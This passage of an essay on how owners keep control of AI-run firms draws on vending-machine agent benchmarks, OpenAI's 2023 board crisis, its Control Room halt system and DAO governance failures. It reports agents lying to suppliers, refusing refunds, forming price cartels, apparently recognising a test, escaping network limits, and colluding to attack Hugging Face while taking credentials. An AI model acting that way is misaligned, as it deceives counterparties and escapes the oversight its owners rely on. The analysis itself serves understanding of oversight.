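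Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives the balances below, each an average over several runs. It also describes how the models behaved, both alone and in the arena, a variant where several models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Balance after one year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
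| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected cartels |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best of these models earned roughly a quarter of that, but progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same series as Grok 4.7, ended its year with $35.

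Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Several cases were almost certainly deliberate. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and unsuccessfully asked its supplier for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the competitor matched it. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

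*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how the price-fixing worked in an arena game from July. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it considered undercutting competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol demanded that the simulated management punish Opus for breaking the agreement. Management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and never acted on any of them.

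In a real market, competitors who agree on a minimum price commit a crime under American antitrust law, regardless of who breaks the agreement first. If the firm were one of Delaware's proposed AI companies, the law would presume that its agent had intended the foreseeable results. The firm would have joined a cartel without its owner asking it to. The owner could have learned of the cartel from the agents' complaints about each other if anyone had read them carefully.

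These results don't show whether honesty is more profitable. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, but GPT-6 Sol lied and earned 93% as much, and a handful of models is too few to separate the effect of lying from everything else that makes a model good at business. The rules also favour short-sighted conduct, because only the balance on the last day of the year counts. A supplier's trust or a customer's goodwill is worth nothing after that, though an owner who planned to stay in business longer would value both.

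### The goal an owner states and the ends she has

These simulated shopkeepers all tried to maximise a bank balance, as they were told to. If anything went wrong, it was that nearly every owner also wants other things, such as to stay out of court and keep her suppliers, which she doesn't mention because a human manager would take them for granted.

By losing money, Andon Market failed at the one thing it was told to do, but it may still have served its owners very well. The company describes the shop as a controlled experiment, not a business it expects to make money from, according to AI Directory. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose beyond marketing for the start-up. Whichever of them is right, $40,000 is not much to pay for five months of data and a front-page story in the *New York Times*. Whether a firm meets its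 stated goal is therefore a poor guide to whether its owner's ends prevail, and even a profitable vending machine can work against those ends.

Andon Labs had a good reason to state a goal it didn't really hold. If it had told Luna that the purpose was to see what an AI manager does, or to attract reporters, Luna might have performed for observers, which would have ruined the experiment. Most owners have no such reason. Ruth meant what she told her pricing agent but left a great deal out.

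Suppose Ruth's supplier agent negotiates as Opus 5.5 did. It falsely tells a haulier who charges £250 a load that a rival charges £200, and the haulier matches that price. Over 400 loads, Ruth saves £20,000. Her monthly report shows that haulage costs have fallen by a fifth, and she is pleased. If she minds cheating a haulier, the agent's congruence with her ends has dropped, but it has improved by the only measure she sees. She should instruct the agent not to lie, though she would have had more trouble foreseeing the canned tomatoes.

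The direction of the error has also changed. In 2025 Claudius lost money because it was too nice. A year later, models from the same company were inventing quotes and refusing refunds. Petersson told *TIME* that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and to follow goals. If so, an owner can't correct for the error just once. An instruction to drive a hard bargain would have helped Claudius, but the same instruction could be dangerous if the supplier replaced the model with one that already lies to get a lower price. Ruth's firm would then behave differently even though her stated goal hadn't changed.

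All this assumes that agents behave in real firms as they do in the simulation, which is far from certain. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November and appears to have known that it was being tested, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details of how the benchmark models demand, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A model that thinks it is playing a game may lie more freely than it would to a real supplier, or it may behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript. The simulation can therefore show that a model is capable of inventing quotes, but not how often one would do so on Ruth's behalf. Her own tests with planted errors have the same weakness, since an adviser that recognises a test may be more careful than usual.

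### Why these owners kept control

The owners of the real shops kept control fairly easily, but they had advantages that few owners of automated firms would have. Andon Labs and Anthropic were close by and ran the shops in order to observe the agents. They could read the agents' messages, change their instructions and switch them off, and they had specialists on hand who knew how to do these things. Andon Labs also kept the lease and the employment contracts in its own name, so it seldom needed an agent's cooperation to carry out its decisions.

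Its attention still had limits. The employee at Andon Market was late for most of his shifts for weeks before the owners stepped in, even though the shop had only about three staff. An owner with several hundred such shops would have to rely on the agents to notice, or on other agents to watch them. Seymour Cash is a discouraging precedent for having agents supervise other agents.

The shops also had unusual freedom in choosing their goals. They could keep losing money every month because their owners covered the losses and got something else in return. A business that depends on its sales can't keep a goal that its customers won't pay for. These shops did not face that constraint, so they hardly test the fourth condition, room to choose.

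In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would buy an existing business for up to $1 million and let an AI run much of it. This would be closer to an ordinary firm. The business would already have customers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and employees who had been hired by a person and might leave if an AI took over. It would also have past accounts, so the new owner could compare the AI's results with those of the people it replaced. That comparison was impossible for a shop that Luna had created from scratch.

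## OpenAI's board and the limits of formal control

Andon Labs could overrule its shop agents because they couldn't leave and take the business with them. OpenAI's board had at least as clear a legal right to overrule its chief executive, Sam Altman, but it was in a much weaker position when it dismissed him in November 2023. Within five days he was on his way back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board lost largely because OpenAI was not an automated firm, so its staff could leave and take the business with them.

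### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in Delaware in December 2015, made it a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company to raise money and kept control of it. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure on 17 November, it called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The independent directors, a majority of the board, held no equity, so they had the residual control rights but no claim to the profit.

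The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job. It gave no examples. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority but believed the person they supervised was limiting what they knew.

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and announced that Greg Brockman would stop chairing the board but stay at the company. Brockman left the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and helped provide its computing power, told reporters it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023).

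The board couldn't rely even on the people it appointed. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four remaining directors, signed it too.

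By the end of 21 November the two sides had agreed on Altman's return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman later regained his seat.

### Why the order failed

A court would probably have upheld the dismissal. But American courts don't order employees to keep working for an employer they want to leave, so the board could have enforced its choice of chief executive and still lost the company's staff.

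OpenAI's board could lock employees out of its offices, code and models. In Hart and Moore's model, that power would have given the board control over the employees if they had needed those particular assets to do their work. But Microsoft could supply computing power, and it already had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, excluding AGI, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes. The employees could therefore have resumed much of their work elsewhere. The bargaining model predicts that the side with less to fall back on will give way. Here that side was the board, which would have been left with a name, some model files and very few people who knew how to build the next model.

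The directors could still have refused, but they would then have had complete control of an almost empty company while its staff worked for an ordinary corporation with no duty to humanity. That would have been hard to justify by the board's own mission. An owner who only wanted OpenAI closed could have ignored the letter. The board could stop the company but not change it, so it met only half of the third condition.

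### If AI had done the work

Some invented numbers illustrate how automation might have changed the outcome. Suppose OpenAI was worth 100 to its mission with its staff and 15 without them, and the board valued replacing Altman at 30. If 90% of the staff left and the value fell in proportion, the board would lose 0.9 × 85, or about 77, which is more than the 30 it would gain, so it should give in.

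Suppose that AI did a fraction m of the work and kept working when people left. The loss would be about 77 × (1 − m). Once m passes 61%, the loss falls below 30 and the board should hold firm. At the 26% that Anthropic estimated for Claude, the loss would be 57 and the board would still give in.

The assumption that losses are proportional probably overstates the board's power. The last few employees might be the ones who know how the agents fit together, and ten of them could then do as much damage by leaving as the whole staff could have in 2023.

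At a fully automated OpenAI, Altman could have left, but there would have been no employees to follow him. The board's order to dismiss him would then have worked only if the agents accepted it, and it may not be easy for agents to tell that a chief executive no longer speaks for the company. The shop agents that believed the *Wall Street Journal*'s forged board document gave everything away, and an agent trained to be suspicious of such documents might reject a real one. A chief executive who controls the agents' instructions could also tell them in advance to treat his own dismissal as an attack. A board would therefore need to secure the administrator's passwords before announcing the dismissal.

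### Staff refusal as a check on owners

Automation makes an owner less dependent on other people's cooperation, which is attractive to the owner but dangerous to everyone else. An owner who wants to cheat customers or release an unsafe product normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a reporter.

Suppose an order needs 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. All 20 will comply only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the copies will mostly decide alike, so all 20 will comply nearly 90% of the time. The owner can also reword a refused order and give it to a copy with no memory of the first attempt.

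Employees don't really decide independently, as the letter shows, and their refusal doesn't always serve the public. In 2023 employees defeated directors who had a legal duty to the mission and owned no shares, while many of the signers had a financial stake in the company. The employees were arguably right to resist a decision that the board wouldn't explain, but their threat would have worked equally well if they had been wrong, because it depended on their value to the company.

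Resignations also give outsiders information. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company's models attacked another firm in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Outsiders might not know why he was leaving, but they could ask him. When an owner switches off an awkward AI agent, there is no announced departure and nobody for outsiders to ask.

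An AI that resists commercial pressure, as Claude did in nearly all of Park's tests, could replace part of this check. But the supplier can train that resistance out of the next version, and Delaware's draft law would let an owner retrain her own agent to remove it herself. If she couldn't remove it, the public would be safer from her, but she would have less control over her firm.

### What could replace dependence on staff

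An automated OpenAI would depend less on employees and more on whoever could copy or interrupt its AI. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run as many copies of the workforce as their computers allow, whereas an engineer who leaves takes only their own skill. The methods for building the next model matter too. Under OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025).

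In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, which should reduce the risk of hold-up. An automated firm would be more vulnerable to hold-up, because it would lose its whole workforce if it lost its computing, whereas human employees can keep working while a computing contract is in dispute.

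The AI itself could also cause trouble, and OpenAI had a warning of this in 2026. Not For Private Gain describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

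These agents were taking tests and were not in conflict with the board. Still, administrator access and other people's passwords are what an AI workforce would need to ignore an owner's order. Ruth can't assume that software will obey just because it can't resign.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI first proposed in December 2024 to free its business from the nonprofit's control. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, it settled on a different plan, which it completed on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "remains in control of the for-profit". The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership stakes at closing.

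| Holder | Share of equity | Power over OpenAI Group's directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all of them and can replace them at any time |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |
| Current and former employees, and investors | 47% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |

With its 26% stake, the Foundation would receive $26 million of a $100 million payout from OpenAI Group, yet it alone chooses the whole board. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not from that stake. Company founders use similar share classes to keep control after selling most of the equity. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry almost no votes.

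The Foundation's control over the board is incomplete. As Not For Private Gain points out, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, these other shareholders held 74%, so in principle they could have reached two-thirds without the Foundation. But holders of about nine-tenths of their shares would have had to back the removal, Microsoft alone could have blocked it, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacements. New share issues can change these figures.

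The Foundation gained a larger fixed share of the profit while its control became narrower. Before the change, the nonprofit could direct the business's management. It held about 2% of the equity but had a right to all profit above the caps on investors' returns, which made it the residual claimant if OpenAI became extremely profitable. The caps are gone, and the Foundation now has its 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the end of 2025, the shares were worth about $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Critics worry that the warrant rewards speed when the public might prefer caution.

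### The attorneys general's conditions

A charity has no owner to sue on its behalf. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents its beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this role to set conditions on the recapitalization.

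On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he attends its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

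The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group changes its mission or sells its main assets. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in its Class N rights. The state can object during that time but cannot veto the change, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. These terms make the Foundation more likely to meet the fifth condition, enforcement, than the board was in 2023.

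If the Foundation's board wanted to dismiss the chief executive today, it would have to go through OpenAI Group's board. Many of the same people would be involved, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, gives this count, which includes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in September became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. The nine shared directors could vote as members of OpenAI Group's board, but in that role they would have to take shareholders' interests into account unless the matter concerned safety or security. If the Foundation's board wanted to replace OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the people it replaced would be its own members.

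Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, counts against the strongest form of that claim. He said his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. But because the company accepted these delays, they don't show what the committee could do if the company resisted, as the staff did in 2023.

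The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group "ensures safety". If so, the Foundation learns about safety mainly from the company it is supposed to oversee. OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the critics want it to confirm that the Foundation's rights will survive the sale.

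### A halt order that takes 35 seconds

The committee's right to halt a release still depends on people obeying it. OpenAI has since built a system that relies much less on people's cooperation. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes later, and an employee acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours from the alert to end it by hand (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

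In November OpenAI's *Control Room* described the company's remedy, a central system of the same name that tracks the jobs its research models are working on and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a model can't produce anything without requesting computing for its next step, and the software that runs the model refuses the request once Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

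Ruth would benefit from a switch like this because it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to stop. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". A faster switch would not have changed that decision. Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's public services have their own shutdown procedures. Stan adds that experts doubt whether a switch is enough for large models, which run across many data centres that their developer may not fully control.

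It also matters who may order a halt. The AI models that monitor OpenAI's research jobs can pause them without waiting for a person. Among people, management decides on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. The committee has the right to halt a release, but that right is worth much more if the committee can carry out the halt itself, or at least check that someone has.

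A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown switch with the companies. If the secretary could stop an automated firm's agents, the firm's owner would share her most basic right with the government, though she might welcome that if the agents had locked her out.

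A switch of this kind could also bring back the threat of a work stoppage, which automation removes. Because Control Room refuses all requests when it fails, anyone who can disable it can stop all the work that depends on it, which in an automated firm would be the work of the entire company. A dismissed chief executive who still had access could shut down the company alone, whereas in 2023 Altman needed most of OpenAI's staff to threaten to leave. The owner would need to revoke his access before dismissing him and have her own means of restarting the agents.

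## The DAO, a fund run by code and governed by votes

OpenAI's directors could give an order, but they needed other people to carry it out. In 2016 a group of programmers tried to create an investment fund without that dependence. They called it The DAO, after the general term "decentralized autonomous organization". The fund had no managers who could ignore its owners. If enough owners voted to pay someone, the money went out automatically.

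The fund ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies so that nobody can quietly alter it. The fund's rules were a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out exactly as its code specifies. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens, tradable units on the blockchain that carried votes and a claim on the fund's returns, much as shares do. By 26 May the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million, according to *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016).

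### How the owners were meant to control it

The fund's 2016 white paper, which a blog reposted as Jentsch (2023), promised investors "direct real-time control" of their money. The DAO couldn't make anything itself, so any token holder could propose a project and ask for ether to carry it out. Holders had at least two weeks to debate the proposal and vote in proportion to their tokens. Any holder could then have the contract count the votes and, if the proposal had passed, send the ether. The fund had automated the middle of the chain of control, where a company has directors and officers. People still voted at the top and did the work at the bottom, whereas an automated firm has people only at the top.

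A vote counted only if enough tokens took part, and this quorum rose with the sum requested:

quorum = 1/5 + 1/3 × (ether requested ÷ all ether the fund had ever received).

A small request needed a turnout of about 20% of all tokens. A request for 30% of the money needed a 30% turnout, and a request for all of it needed 53.33%.

A quorum doesn't stop a majority from robbing everyone else. Suppose the fund holds 100 ether and someone buys 60% of the tokens for 60. He proposes to pay himself the whole 100, votes yes, and gains 40 at the other holders' expense. The DAO's remedy was the split, which let any holder propose a new fund and, after seven days, move a proportional share of the ether there without a quorum or the others' agreement. An ordinary proposal took at least fourteen days, so the other holders could leave with their 40 before the vote ended, and the attacker would get back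 only his own 60.

This protected only holders who paid attention. For the rest, the fund had a curator, who controlled the list of addresses that could receive money under a proposal. The white paper concedes that this gave the curator considerable power.

Mark and colleagues warned that the voting rules gave investors reasons to vote strategically instead of for what they wanted. They called for a moratorium, but three weeks later the fund lost its money in a way that hardly involved voting.

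### The drain

On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining The DAO through the split, the feature meant to protect minorities. Vitalik Buterin (2016), a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the flaw the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. The attacker called the split function, then called it again from inside the first call, and so collected the same ether many times in a single transaction. A bank would have the same problem if its tellers handed over cash before recording the withdrawal, because a customer with £10 in the account could ask for it thirty times before the teller recorded anything and leave with £300.

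The token holders could do very little with their votes. They couldn't block the split, because it didn't need their consent. The curator's list didn't help either, since it covered only payments under proposals. Moving all the remaining ether to a repaired contract would have taken two weeks and a turnout of more than half of all tokens. They could leave by splitting, but that took seven days, and the attacker was following investors who tried it, so that he or she could attack their new funds too, according to Hacking Distributed (2016).

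A group of friendly hackers saved the rest of the money by using the same flaw to move it into a second fund that they controlled. The ether they moved was originally worth around $100 million, and the attacker had taken roughly a third of the total. Nobody had voted to authorise the friendly hackers, and the owners had to trust them to give the money back.

The attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether yet because it had gone into a new fund with the same rules as the old one, and the code blocked withdrawals from any new fund for about 27 days. This delay protected the owners more than their voting rights did.

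### The rescue

The people who ran Ethereum had to make the next decisions. At the time, miners' computers added transactions to the blockchain, and a transaction didn't go through if most miners ran software that rejected it. Developers first proposed a temporary freeze on the fund's money. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) announced that the developers would let "the people running Ethereum" decide. Miners who supported the freeze had to start their software with an extra setting, and those who did nothing counted as opposed. Days before the freeze was due to start, researchers found that it would let attackers overload the network, and the developers dropped the plan.

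The remaining option was a hard fork, a software change that would alter who held the ether. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor "any other single entity" could decide whether to fork. An online poll of ether holders determined whether the most widely used version of the software would make the change by default.

The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, nearly the whole fund, from the attacker and the friendly hackers into a recovery contract, where token holders could exchange every 100 tokens for 1 ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners had adopted the fork and that holders had already received 4.5 million ether. By the time of the fork, 33 days after the drain began, the attacker could have started the withdrawal procedure but couldn't have finished it, because a payment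 from the new fund also needed two weeks of debate.

Some people objected to this solution (Fortune, 2016), and a minority kept running the old software, under which the attacker still had the ether. Ethereum split into two blockchains with separate currencies, ETH and ETC. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) confirmed that anyone who had held ether before the fork now had both. The foundation put its resources into ETH.

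The owners got nearly all their money back through control held outside the firm, by miners, developers and ether holders, many of whom had no stake in The DAO. They had an unusually strong reason to help, since the fund held 16% of all ether by Mark and colleagues' count. The owners of a smaller fund would probably have had to rely on the courts. A year later the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2017), warned that federal securities law applies to such "virtual" organisations. But a court can't reverse a payment on Ethereum, so it has to find the thief or persuade the people who run the network to act.

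### Who votes in later DAOs

Thousands of DAOs have followed, and researchers can study their votes because the records are public. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) started with 7,864 organisations on the voting platform Tally and kept the 54 whose tokens they could reliably match to market data. In October 2026, the typical DAO's recent votes had drawn 4.3% of all its tokens, about a fifth of the turnout The DAO required for even a small payment. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

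Holders who don't want to vote can usually delegate their votes to someone else. In the typical DAO, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten had 98%. Madhwal and colleagues could work out how many delegates it took to reach the quorum in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of them the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than the total delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated. These figures don't show that anyone has taken over a DAO, because a delegate who meets the quorum may still lose the vote.

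Low turnout has causes besides apathy. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, 36 of which require holders to register before they vote. On average, holders had registered 21% of the tokens that could carry votes. Many of the other tokens were on exchanges or in lending programs, which often can't or don't register them. When the exchange Binance registered to vote in the DAO Uniswap in 2022, the outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

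Some DAOs let people vote only if they lock up their tokens, sometimes for up to four years. Many holders avoid this by handing their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes, and gives the holder a tradable substitute that still pays income. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the votes in Curve, a DAO. Its customers have kept all or most of the residual claim and given up control, apparently willingly.

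Voting can still work when holders have time and a reason to pay attention. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, DigixDAO's holders voted to dissolve it and take back its ether, which was worth more than their tokens. At Indexed Finance, a prominent member noticed a proposal that would have emptied the treasury, and enough holders voted against it at the last minute to defeat it.

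### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Its emergency rule allowed a proposal that had been public for 24 hours to take effect at once if two-thirds of the votes supported it. New depositors could vote immediately.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that the code that did the real work was hidden elsewhere, so holders who looked at the proposal during the 24 hours could easily have missed it. On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction is void. In that one transaction, as *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes,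 the attacker

1. borrowed the money and used it to obtain about 80% of the votes,
2. voted for the proposal and put it into effect,
3. received Beanstalk's assets, and
4. repaid the loan.

The attacker stole about $77 million of users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own currency, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), a statement from the development team. The better-known figure of $182 million, which includes Beanstalk's own currency, comes from the analytics company PeckShield, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022). The *SoK* survey gives $182 million as the total damage and about $76 million as the attacker's profit.

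The man who bought 60% of The DAO in the example above had to pay for his tokens, and he would have been left holding them if the plan had failed. Beanstalk's attacker owned almost nothing before or after the transaction. The other holders had no time to vote no or withdraw their money, because the attacker gained a majority, used it and gave it up in that single transaction.

After the attack on Beanstalk, the development team paused the project, and nobody forked Ethereum to reverse the attack. The pause shows that some people could still stop the project, even though Beanstalk's documentation describes its decisions before the attack as "entirely on-chain and autonomous". Holders now vote on a separate website, and any five of nine human signers can carry out the result. Under rules posted on the voting site Goverland, the signers must follow the vote unless a flash loan or a similar attack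 has compromised it.

Beanstalk could also have made voters hold their tokens for a while before voting. Pahari and colleagues cite a study in which ten of 28 real attacks on DAOs relied on buying votes on the open market. Among the DAOs they examined themselves, none that make voters lock up their tokens had suffered such an attack. An attacker who has to keep the tokens loses money when the theft destroys their value. The same group's *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes rules that make it harder to win by holding votes back until the final minutes. Three DAOs extend a vote by two days if it reaches the quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day.

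### What carries over to automated firms

An owner's vote or order is useless if the firm can do the damage before it takes effect. Suppose Ruth's supplier agent starts paying a fraudulent haulier £500 an hour. If she only finds out from her monthly report, she will have lost £360,000, more than the firm earns in a year. If her bank warned her at once and she could stop the payments within an hour, she would lose at most £500. She could also slow the agent down by having the bank cap its payments at £2,000 a day unless she approves more, which would limit the month's loss to about £60,000. The 27-day delay protected The DAO's owners in the same way, although it had a different purpose.

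A firm with thousands of owners can't call a vote every time something looks wrong, so many DAOs let a small group act first. Madhwal and colleagues describe how the lending platform Aave paused some of its markets in November 2023 after someone found a security flaw, then left the recovery to ordinary votes. At Compound, another lending platform, an upgrade that holders had approved began giving away tokens by mistake in 2021, and the correction had to go through the same slow voting process. But a group that can stop the firm in an emergency also has power over its owners. In half of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, voting takes place off the blockchain, and the owners depend on someone they trust to carry out the result.

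Beanstalk's problem could also arise in a firm with one owner. If Ruth's agents obey whoever has her password, a thief needs it only long enough for the agents to empty the account. She could require a second confirmation a day later for any order to sell assets or change the bank details, though this would also delay her own orders.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on the code being fixed. The DAO's contract had no way to detect that thirty withdrawals of the same money must be a mistake, and Beanstalk's had no way to check why a stranger suddenly had 80% of the votes. An AI agent might do both, and Ruth could tell it in plain English to hold any payment that looked like theft. It could in principle follow the same rule as Beanstalk's nine signers. But it would then be deciding which of its owners' votes to obey. It might refuse a genuine vote to replace it, or accept a forged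 one, as the shop agents did with the *Wall Street Journal*'s document. Anyone can also read fixed code beforehand. Mark and colleagues found problems in The DAO's voting rules before the fund had paid for a single project, but Ruth can't work out from a model's files what it will do with her money.

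## Shareholder votes cast by funds and by software

Token holders in The DAO could vote on every payment their fund made. Shareholders in a public company vote on much less, and most shares now belong to institutions that vote on savers' behalf.

Suppose a listed American company buys Ruth's warehouse for $2 million, and she puts the money into an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list instead of choosing among them. If the company that bought her warehouse is worth $5 billion and makes up 0.01% of the fund, Ruth's stake in it is worth $200. She used to own the whole warehouse and now owns one 25-millionth of the company that owns it. She can't vote even that stake herself, because the fund is the legal shareholder.

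### What shareholders can decide

Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* explains that American law requires public companies to hold an annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and vote on other business. A company also normally needs shareholders' approval to merge, change its charter or move its legal home to another state. Shareholders can't set prices, appoint the chief executive, order a dividend or choose which AI agents run the business.

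Shareholders' votes on executives' pay are only advisory, and so are most of shareholders' own proposals, although companies can feel pressure to take these proposals seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Shareholders who wanted cheap storage for growers could elect directors who agreed with them, but a vote telling the company to provide it would usually not be binding.

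Binding votes do stop some deals. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes how shareholders blocked CoreWeave's purchase of Core Scientific, Alcon's purchase of STAAR Surgical and a buyout of TaskUs. In each case, one or two investors with large stakes of between 6% and 28% led the opposition.

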